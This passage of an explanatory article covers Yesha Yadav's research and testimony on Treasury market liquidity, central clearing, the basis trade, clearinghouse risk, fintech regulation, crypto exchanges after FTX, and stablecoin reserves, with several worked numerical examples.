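The 2024 follow-up, *The Failed Promise of Treasuries in Financial Regulation*, examines the banks and funds that rely on Treasuries for safety. Yadav wrote it with Pradeep Yadav, a finance professor at the University of Oklahoma. Public rules require financial firms to hold Treasuries so that they can sell them in a crisis, and private lenders accept Treasuries as collateral for the same reason. Both practices rest on the assumption that someone will always pay a fair price for Treasuries, and both depend on primary dealers to do so.

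In a crisis, a dealer may not have enough cash both to buy the Treasuries that banks are selling and to renew its repo loans to hedge funds. Because the collateral seems so safe, the dealer has probably never looked closely at the funds' finances. Once failures seem possible, it can't tell which borrowers are sound, so it makes sense to lend less to all of them. Borrowers who lose their loans then have to sell Treasuries, which puts more demand on dealers' cash.

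The figures for March 2020 support this account. Trading costs rose by between 50% and 500%, and the quantity of bonds on offer at quoted prices fell to between 10% and 38% of its earlier level. The article cites research by Matthias Fleckenstein and Francis Longstaff showing that Treasuries also traded well below fair value during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and often between 2015 and 2020.

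The article proposes three remedies: more transparency in trading and repo, consolidated oversight of the two, and a duty on primary dealers to keep trading in a crisis. The duty is the boldest and riskiest of these. It would make dealers buy bonds just when they expect to lose money on them, and being a primary dealer is voluntary. Gelpern worried that dealers would leave early for fear of being trapped. The duty would probably have to come with some reward in normal times or a promise of central bank money in a crisis.

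### The clearing mandate

In December 2023 the SEC adopted rules that will send most Treasury trades through a clearinghouse by requiring clearinghouse members to clear most of their repo trades and many of their cash trades, which are outright purchases and sales. In September 2024 the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said traders cleared fewer than 20% of cash trades and around 20–30% of repo. By an industry estimate, the rules could add more than $4 trillion of clearing a day.

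The mandate's main feature matches Yadav's 2021 proposal, though others had also argued for it. Yadav and Joshua Younger, a policy adviser at the New York Fed, credit the economist Darrell Duffie, who argued for central clearing in 2020, with pioneering the recent version of the idea. In their 2025 essay, which Younger co-wrote in a personal capacity, they took no position on whether the mandate was wise.

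One hoped-for benefit of central clearing is more room on dealers' balance sheets. Suppose a dealer borrows $10 billion overnight from a money market fund and lends $10 billion overnight to a hedge fund, both against Treasuries. Because the trades are with different parties, they don't cancel out in the accounts, and a leverage rule requires a bank-owned dealer to hold capital against the loan. If a clearinghouse stands between the dealer and both funds, the trades can cancel, leaving the dealer room for more. But Yadav and Younger concluded that the gain might be small. They cite research showing that dealers already offset most of these positions in other ways, and a separate capital charge on the largest banks ignores the cancellation.

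Clearing would also give regulators better data and reduce the number of trades that fail to settle, although such failures are already less common than they were. The most useful change for stability may be that a clearinghouse would require margin, which protects lenders if prices fall. According to the Office of Financial Research, a data agency within the Treasury Department, about 70% of bilateral repo, which two parties arrange directly, has no margin.

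Traders could avoid the clearing mandate by changing the form of their deals. They can replace a repo with a securities loan, which has much the same economic effect. A dealer can arrange a repo between two clients and guarantee it for a fee without becoming a party. Funds can also move their trading abroad, and almost a third of hedge funds, by value, are already based in the Cayman Islands. The Chicago Fed's *Is a Treasury Clearing Mandate the Path to Increased Central Clearing?* (2021) had earlier expressed doubt that a mandate would work without broad changes to the market's design.

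Clearing alone would not prevent a repeat of March 2020. A clearinghouse protects a trader whose counterparty defaults, as Yadav and Younger point out, but it does not supply buyers when everyone wants to sell.

As of December 2026, the clearing deadlines are December 31, 2026, for cash trades and June 30, 2027, for repo, according to the SEC's *Treasury Clearing Implementation*. The SEC had postponed both by a year in February 2025, as Orrick reported in *SEC releases two updates related to clearing of U.S. Treasury securities* (2025). On October 30, 2026, it exempted some repos with foreign counterparties and some between affiliated firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026). Some cross-border trading will therefore legally stay outside the mandate.

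The SEC has delayed a decision on a new fund that one Treasury clearinghouse wants in case a member goes bankrupt. Smaller brokers complain that they would pay to cover losses from the largest members, according to Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review*.

### How a basis trade leads to a forced sale

Much of the recent concern about Treasuries focuses on the basis trade, in which a hedge fund buys a Treasury with borrowed money and sells a matching futures contract to profit from a small gap between their prices. The two prices should meet when the contract expires, so the fund is not betting on whether Treasuries will rise or fall.

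In a hypothetical example, a fund buys $100 million of Treasuries and sells matching futures that expire in three months. After interest and other costs, the price gap between the two is worth $100,000. That is a poor return on $100 million, so the fund borrows $98 million through repo, puts up the other $2 million itself, and posts $2 million of margin on the futures. Earning $100,000 on that $4 million in three months is a return of about 10% a year.

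Then a panic begins. The futures rise 3%, but the bonds, which have become hard to sell, rise only 2%. The fund has lost $3 million on the futures and must pay the clearinghouse in cash that day. The clearinghouse also doubles the margin to $4 million because prices have become volatile. The fund now needs $5 million but has only $1 million to spare, and nobody will lend against its $2 million gain on the bonds.

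So the fund sells half the bonds for $51 million and repays half the repo loan, $49 million, which leaves $2 million. It also buys back half the futures, and the margin it has already posted is now enough for the rest. It pays the loss with the $2 million and its spare $1 million. The fund has sold $51 million of bonds to raise $2 million, in a market that already had too many sellers. If it could have held on for three months, it would have made its $100,000.

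Repo lenders can force the same kind of sale by refusing to renew their loans. Daniel Barth and Jay Kahn, whom Yadav cites, estimate that hedge funds sold more than $200 billion of Treasuries during the market stress of March 2020.

### The House testimony of April 2026

On April 29, 2026, a House task force on monetary policy and the Treasury market held a hearing on derivatives. In *Written Testimony of Yesha Yadav* (2026), Yadav estimated the basis trade at about $1 trillion and said it had stayed near that level since late 2023. She expected it to grow because of a change due the next day.

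A fund with bonds at one clearinghouse and futures at another normally posts full margin at both, even though a loss on one side usually comes with a gain on the other. Cross-margining replaces the two requirements with a single one for the combined position. The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC), which clears Treasuries, and CME, which clears the futures, had offered it since 2004 to members trading for themselves. On April 15 the SEC and the CFTC allowed them to extend it to customers from April 30, with margin savings of up to 80%.

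If the fund in the example cleared both sides and got the full saving, its margin would fall from $4 million to $800,000. Alternatively, it could keep the $4 million in margin and carry a $500 million position. Cross-margining would also make a sudden doubling of margin less likely, because the clearinghouses would take the offsetting bonds into account. But the fund lost $1 million when the two prices moved apart, which is more than $800,000 of margin would cover.

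Yadav welcomed the change, but told the task force that regulators were losing their ability to monitor the activity it would encourage. FINRA's reporting rules apply to brokers and dealers, so a hedge fund's trades are reported only by the firms it deals with. If the fund borrows from five dealers, nobody adds up the total. Many funds also hold Treasuries against interest-rate swaps, which exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. A regulator would have to see the cash bonds, the repo loan and the swap together to judge the risk of this "swap spread" trade, but Yadav said that "no single regulator currently sees all three."

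The Office of Financial Research was meant to fill such gaps, and in 2024 it adopted a rule to collect data on bilateral repo. By the time of the hearing, its staff had shrunk from 196 to about 100, with a reported target of 70. In June 2025, more than fifty economists and former officials, including former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, had warned Congress against such cuts.

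Coordination among the agencies had improved a little. In March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC signed a memorandum on sharing data, the kind of agreement Yadav had recommended in 2021, but it covers only those two agencies. They had not yet finished the confidentiality arrangements that would give them direct access to each other's data. Yadav's proposal that FSOC take the lead has made less progress, and she told the task force it was unclear what role the council was prepared to play.

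Yadav also made the case for the trade. Pension funds and other asset managers buy Treasury futures because they are a cheap way to manage interest-rate risk. Hedge funds meet this demand by selling futures while buying the matching bonds, which keeps futures and bond prices in line and adds buyers for government debt.

The events of April 2025 support the defence. During the turmoil over US tariffs, ten-year yields rose by about 0.6 percentage points in two days, by Yadav's account. The New York Fed found that funds abandoning swap spread trades had contributed to the rise, but the Dallas Fed found that basis positions stayed notably stable. Sharp market moves therefore do not always set off the chain of forced sales in the example. The Dallas Fed also noted that conditions had been favourable for the basis trade and might not always be. Cross-margining has since made it possible to run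 the trade with less margin.

Yadav asked for better data and for agencies able to analyse it across the whole market. She did not say which agency should be in charge, or propose a limit on how much hedge funds can borrow. Better data would help regulators see a dangerous build-up of borrowing, but they would still need the power to act.

### When a clearinghouse has to sell Treasuries

The last part of the testimony covered a danger that Yadav and Younger had described the year before. A clearinghouse holds much of its margin in Treasuries and expects to turn them into cash if a member fails. But a large member is most likely to fail when the Treasury market is in trouble, perhaps after a wave of forced sales by basis traders.

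Suppose a member fails and leaves a loss of $4.8 billion, against which the clearinghouse holds $5 billion of the member's Treasuries. In a normal market, it sells them and has $200 million left over. In a panic, it might get 5% less, or $4.75 billion, and be $50 million short. Its sales also push down the value of the Treasuries it holds from every other member, so it has to ask those members for more margin, and some of them sell Treasuries to pay. Other clearinghouses also hold Treasuries, so the trouble could spread to them.

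FICC's members promise to lend it cash in an emergency, but they may be short of cash themselves by then. A clearinghouse may also fail to see a risk building, since a fund can split its positions among several clearinghouses without any of them knowing its total exposure. When Yadav testified, this was a future risk because FICC was still the main venue, but the SEC now counts three Treasury clearing agencies. One of the new agencies, CME Securities Clearing, began operating on December 7, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CME Group Launches Treasury Clearing Agency Ahead of U.S. Mandate* (2026).

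This dependence on Treasuries exists without clearing too. A dealer holding a failed hedge fund's collateral has to sell it into the same bad market, often with no margin to cover the loss. Clearing adds margin and a shared fund, though it also concentrates the risk in a few institutions. The Federal Reserve can break the cycle by buying Treasuries or lending against them, as it did in March 2020, and it has had standing repo facilities since July 2021. The danger Yadav describes is therefore greatest if the Fed is slow to act or its cash does not reach the firms that need it.

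## Financial technology, crypto and stablecoins, 2019 to 2026

Besides the markets for shares and Treasuries, which regulators have supervised for decades, Yadav has studied products so new that regulators first have to decide which rules apply to them. She began with fintech, the use of digital technology in finance, then turned to crypto exchanges and later to stablecoins, whose issuers are now large buyers of Treasuries.

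### The innovation trilemma

Regulators of new financial products want clear rules, market integrity and innovation. In *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma*, Brummer and Yadav (2019) argued that regulators can fully achieve at most two of these three goals. Market integrity here includes protecting customers and keeping the financial system stable.

One of the paper's examples is the robo-adviser, a program that invests clients' money. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, the robo-adviser Betterment, which managed $4.8 billion, temporarily stopped trading to spare clients the high cost of trading in a volatile market. It was debatable whether Betterment had properly warned clients that it might do this. The paper does not apply all three pairings to robo-advice, but its reasoning is easy to extend.

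A regulator that wanted clear rules and integrity could require a human adviser to approve every trade. Clients would be safer, but the service would lose most of its cost advantage. A regulator that wanted clear rules and innovation could let any firm offer robo-advice as long as it told clients that a program was managing their money. That rule would be simple but would leave clients exposed to bad programs and sudden halts. One that wanted innovation and integrity could write detailed rules on testing, halts and capital, with exemptions for different firms and clients. Small firms might then struggle to understand the rules or pay for lawyers.

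Brummer and Yadav thought fintech made these choices harder. It uses unfamiliar data and machine-learning programs whose behaviour is difficult to predict, and it splits services among small specialist firms. Regulators therefore know less about the risks when they write the rules.

One objection to the trilemma is that the three goals often support one another. Brummer and Yadav accept some of this. New technology can help regulators detect fraud, and simple rules make it easier for small firms to compete. They also note that firms may break rules they don't understand, so complex rules can damage the market integrity they are meant to protect. Where existing rules are badly designed, a regulator may be able to improve on all three goals. The trilemma is more convincing as a description of the choices that remain after those improvements than as a strict law. Brummer and Yadav also don't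 explain how to measure whether a goal has been fully achieved, so the claim that regulators can achieve "at most two" is hard to test.

The article describes four tools that regulators use to soften the trade-offs:

- Informal guidance is quick, but it gives firms no guarantees and teaches the regulator little.
- Pilots produce better evidence. In 2016, for example, the SEC began comparing one-cent and five-cent price steps across 1,400 smaller companies' shares.
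- Licences let regulators check firms before they enter the market, though vague conditions can put firms off applying.
- "Sandboxes" let firms test products on real customers under relaxed rules. Australia's allowed up to 200 retail clients.

A small test limits harm but also limits what the regulator can learn. Advice that works for 200 people may be dangerous if it sends a large part of the population into similar funds. Brummer and Yadav recommended closer cooperation among regulators at home and abroad, supplemented by industry self-regulation.

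### FTX and the 2023 Senate testimony

Self-regulation became Yadav's main proposal for crypto after the exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, with about $8 billion of customers' money apparently missing. FTX had more than 130 entities. It matched buyers with sellers, held their assets and settled their trades, while its affiliate Alameda Research traded against customers.

On February 14, 2023, Yadav told the Senate Banking Committee that crypto exchanges should have to become self-regulatory organizations, as US stock exchanges are. Crypto exchanges would write rules for their own markets, monitor trading and punish offenders. Regulators would first check their governance, finances and protection of customers' assets, which would give exchanges a reason to improve before they applied.

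Yadav suggested that a joint panel of the SEC and the CFTC could license the exchanges. The agencies disagreed about which crypto tokens were securities and which were commodities, but they could start without settling this by using a definition of "digital assets" they had already agreed on for another purpose. Smaller venues that run on software and leave customers in control of their assets would face lighter requirements.

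Yadav acknowledged that an exchange has a conflict of interest when it polices its own customers, and a worse one when an affiliate trades against them. Lawmakers could ban such trading, separate the exchange's units, or rely on warnings to customers, but she did not choose among these options. Warnings alone would probably have done little at FTX, where customers could not see how the group was using their money.

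Yadav had argued in 2019 that stock exchanges were failing to police their markets and should be liable for the resulting losses. In her testimony, she relied instead on penalties from regulators and stressed that self-regulation would only complement public oversight. FTX's regulator in the Bahamas could not see all of the group's entities. A US licensing panel would have needed to see the whole group to do better.

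Another witness, Lee Reiners, wanted Congress to put the SEC in charge of crypto, according to CoinMarketCap's *Scenes from the Senate's 'Crypto Crash' Hearing*. He argued that the SEC had more expertise and resources than the CFTC, and a legal duty to protect investors. His proposal would have settled which agency was responsible, but Yadav's plan would have let the agencies begin before Congress divided up their powers.

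### Making policy through lawsuits and bankruptcies

Because crypto lacked a full set of rules, much of the early law on it came from court cases. *Regulation by Enforcement*, which Yadav wrote with Brummer and the legal scholar David Zaring, examines one source of these cases, the practice of agencies making policy by suing firms instead of writing rules. The SEC brought 30 crypto cases in 2021, 50% more than in 2020.

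The paper found that agencies are generally free to choose between lawsuits and rulemaking. A lawsuit can stop misconduct quickly, and it may be the only option if Congress has not clearly authorized the agency to write a rule. But rulemaking draws on more information, because the agency must publish a proposal and answer comments. Agencies may also sue a few prominent firms and leave similar ones alone. The courts had not settled whether an agency may sue specifically to avoid rulemaking, and the paper warned that recent Supreme Court decisions could narrow agencies' freedom to choose. It took no position for or against the practice. Caroline Pham, then the CFTC's acting chair, later announced that her agency would end it, according to Compliance Week's *All Regulation By Enforcement articles*.

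Yadav and the bankruptcy lawyer Robert Stark studied crypto bankruptcies in *The Bankruptcy Court as Crypto Market Regulator* (2024). When FTX, Celsius, BlockFi and Voyager failed in 2022, bankruptcy judges had to do some of the work that would normally fall to the SEC, the CFTC and the Federal Reserve. For instance, they had to decide who owned the assets customers had deposited.

In January 2023 Judge Martin Glenn ruled that crypto in Celsius's interest-bearing accounts belonged to Celsius. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Collapses Force Bankruptcy Judges to Act Like Regulators* reported that this made thousands of customers unsecured creditors, with little chance of recovering all their money. A rule on how exchanges must hold customers' assets could have settled who owned the crypto before anyone deposited money. Stark told Bloomberg Law that bankruptcy "can't really fix the whole financial ecosystem".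 A judge dividing a failed firm's remaining assets has no power to set standards for solvent firms.

### Why stablecoin issuers hold Treasuries

In 2025 Yadav and Brendan Malone, a former Federal Reserve Board staff member, combined her work on crypto and Treasuries in a paper, *Stablecoins and the US Treasury Market*. Vanderbilt Law School has summarized its main arguments.

A stablecoin issuer takes in a dollar, creates a token and promises to buy it back for a dollar. It needs reserves it can quickly turn into cash. Treasuries usually meet that need, and the issuer profits from the interest they pay. Tether, the largest issuer, reported $113 billion of exposure to Treasuries and was their seventh-largest buyer in 2024.

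A run could force a stablecoin issuer to sell Treasury bills. In a hypothetical example, an issuer has $100 billion of tokens in circulation, backed by $10 billion in bank deposits and $90 billion in Treasury bills. After a rumour of fraud, holders redeem $30 billion in two days. The deposits cover the first $10 billion, so the issuer has to sell $20 billion of bills. If it accepts prices 0.25% below normal, it loses $50 million.

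The issuer could probably survive that loss. The greater danger is that it cannot find enough buyers in time, especially when New York is closed and Treasury trading is thinner. If redemptions slow, other holders will rush to redeem, forcing the issuer to sell even more. Those sales push down bill prices and use up dealers' capacity to buy from anyone else.

Trouble could also start in the Treasury market. If dealers stopped buying, as many did in March 2020, an issuer might struggle to meet even ordinary redemptions. Holders could then lose confidence in the stablecoin even though its reserves were worth enough to repay everyone.

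The GENIUS Act of July 2025, the first comprehensive federal law on stablecoins, ties the stablecoin and Treasury markets more closely. It requires issuers to back every token with high-quality liquid assets and forbids them to lend those assets. The permitted assets include Treasury bills maturing within 93 days, repo backed by Treasuries, insured bank deposits and government money market funds, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Stablecoins and the US Treasury Market*.

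Short maturities reduce the risk. If yields jump by one percentage point, a three-month bill loses only about 0.25% of its value. An issuer whose bills mature evenly over 13 weeks also gets back about a thirteenth of the money each week without selling anything, though that would be too slow to meet a two-day run.

### Demand for government debt and the risk of a run

The value of stablecoins in circulation grew from $2 billion in 2019 to more than $230 billion in early 2025. In an undated white paper that is probably more recent, the bank Citizens put the total at about $295 billion and found that flows of this size had not materially distorted the $6.8 trillion Treasury bill market.

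Many people welcome stablecoin issuers as new buyers of US government debt. President Trump has said that stablecoins strengthen the dollar's position as a reserve currency, according to Protos' *Could a Tether collapse destabilize the US Treasury market?* Yadav and Malone also saw a benefit, because issuers were buying government debt while China and Japan had reduced their holdings. In 2024 issuers bought $40 billion of Treasury bills, more than most foreign buyers, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary of *Stablecoins and safe asset prices*.

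Not all of this demand is new. If an American moves $1,000 from a government money market fund into a stablecoin, the fund may sell Treasury bills while the issuer buys them. Someone who swaps a weak local currency for a dollar stablecoin is more likely to add to demand. Citizens' *Stablecoins* makes a similar distinction and predicts that more of the demand may replace existing holdings as institutions adopt stablecoins.

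The best available estimates support both the benefit and the warning. In *Stablecoins and safe asset prices*, Ahmed and Aldasoro (2025) used daily data from 2021 to 2025 and found that an unusually large inflow into stablecoins lowered three-month Treasury yields by 0.02 to 0.025 percentage points within ten days. Outflows raised yields by two to three times as much. Because Treasury yields might also influence stablecoin flows, their revised version (2026) uses crypto price movements unrelated to traditional markets to isolate the effect of flows on yields.

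These effects are small, at less than 0.08 percentage points even for outflows, but they have grown with the market. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about redemptions. It concludes that even a conservatively backed stablecoin may depend on dealers' capacity and on working Treasury and repo markets to keep redeeming tokens for a full dollar. It adds that the blockchains themselves may fail when holders need to move their tokens.

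Yadav and Malone's warning is mainly about a larger stablecoin market. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has estimated that stablecoins could reach $3 trillion by 2030. If holders redeemed a tenth of that, issuers would need $300 billion, more than the roughly $200 billion of Treasuries that hedge funds sold in March 2020. Some of the money would probably return to Treasury bills through money market funds, though perhaps not soon enough to help the issuers.

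### Are stablecoins money?

Even when a stablecoin has good reserves, its holders may not be able to access them. Yadav took up this problem with the law professors Christopher Odinet and Andrea Tosato in "The Moneyness of Stablecoins", forthcoming in the *Yale Law Journal*. The three summarized the article in June 2026 in "Are Stablecoins Money?", a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They treat being money as a matter of degree and propose four tests.

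A stablecoin holder's claim is defined by what the holder owns and who owes it. Most people buy stablecoins on an exchange, while issuers generally promise by contract to redeem them only for a small group of approved institutions. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to redeem tokens but does not settle whether every holder can demand redemption.

Safety means confidence that the issuer will pay, and that holders will recover their money if it fails. In 2023, the issuer Circle had more than $3 billion of its reserves stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank, and its USDC token fell to 88 cents. The act now gives holders priority in an issuer's bankruptcy over even the trustee and rescue lenders. The authors think this could backfire, because nobody may be willing to run the case without being sure of getting paid.

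A stablecoin has discharge capacity if handing it over settles a debt. A customer might send a shop 500 tokens through a platform that fails midway. For an ordinary electronic bank transfer, the law determines when the debt is paid and who bears the loss, but stablecoins have no equivalent rule.

An instrument is negotiable if it passes to a new owner free of other people's claims. Someone who buys a token in good faith generally gets clear ownership of it. But the right to redeem the token is legally separate, so an earlier owner's lender, for example, might still have a claim to that right.

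Stablecoins have grown quickly despite these defects. A holder who can sell a token on an exchange for nearly a dollar has little reason to ask about redemption rights. The defects matter most in a crisis, when the exchange price falls and only approved institutions can redeem tokens with the issuer for a full dollar.

The authors propose five changes if lawmakers want stablecoins to work more like money:

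- letting qualifying issuers keep reserves at the Federal Reserve
- insurance paid for by the industry
- a secured claim on the reserves for holders
- a rule on when a stablecoin payment is final
- a redemption right that always travels with the token

The first would also address much of the danger Yadav and Malone described, since an issuer with cash at the Fed would not have to sell Treasuries in a run. But the more cash issuers kept there, the fewer Treasuries they would buy, and the government would lose some of the demand it hopes for.

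### The April 2026 policy summit

In April 2026 Yadav led the first Digital Assets and Emerging Technology Policy Summit, an invitation-only meeting of regulators, members of Congress, academics and industry leaders. Vanderbilt University hosted it with the Blockchain Association, an industry group whose members have a commercial interest in the rules under discussion.

At a digital assets policy summit she led, Yadav interviewed the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, about cooperation with the SEC, prediction markets and perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. Other panels included speakers from the trading firm Robinhood, the crypto investor Paradigm and the bank Morgan Stanley, according to Analysis Group's *Affiliate Yesha Yadav Leads Digital Assets Policy Summit* (2026). Analysis Group, a consultancy where Yadav is an affiliate, supplied two of the moderators.
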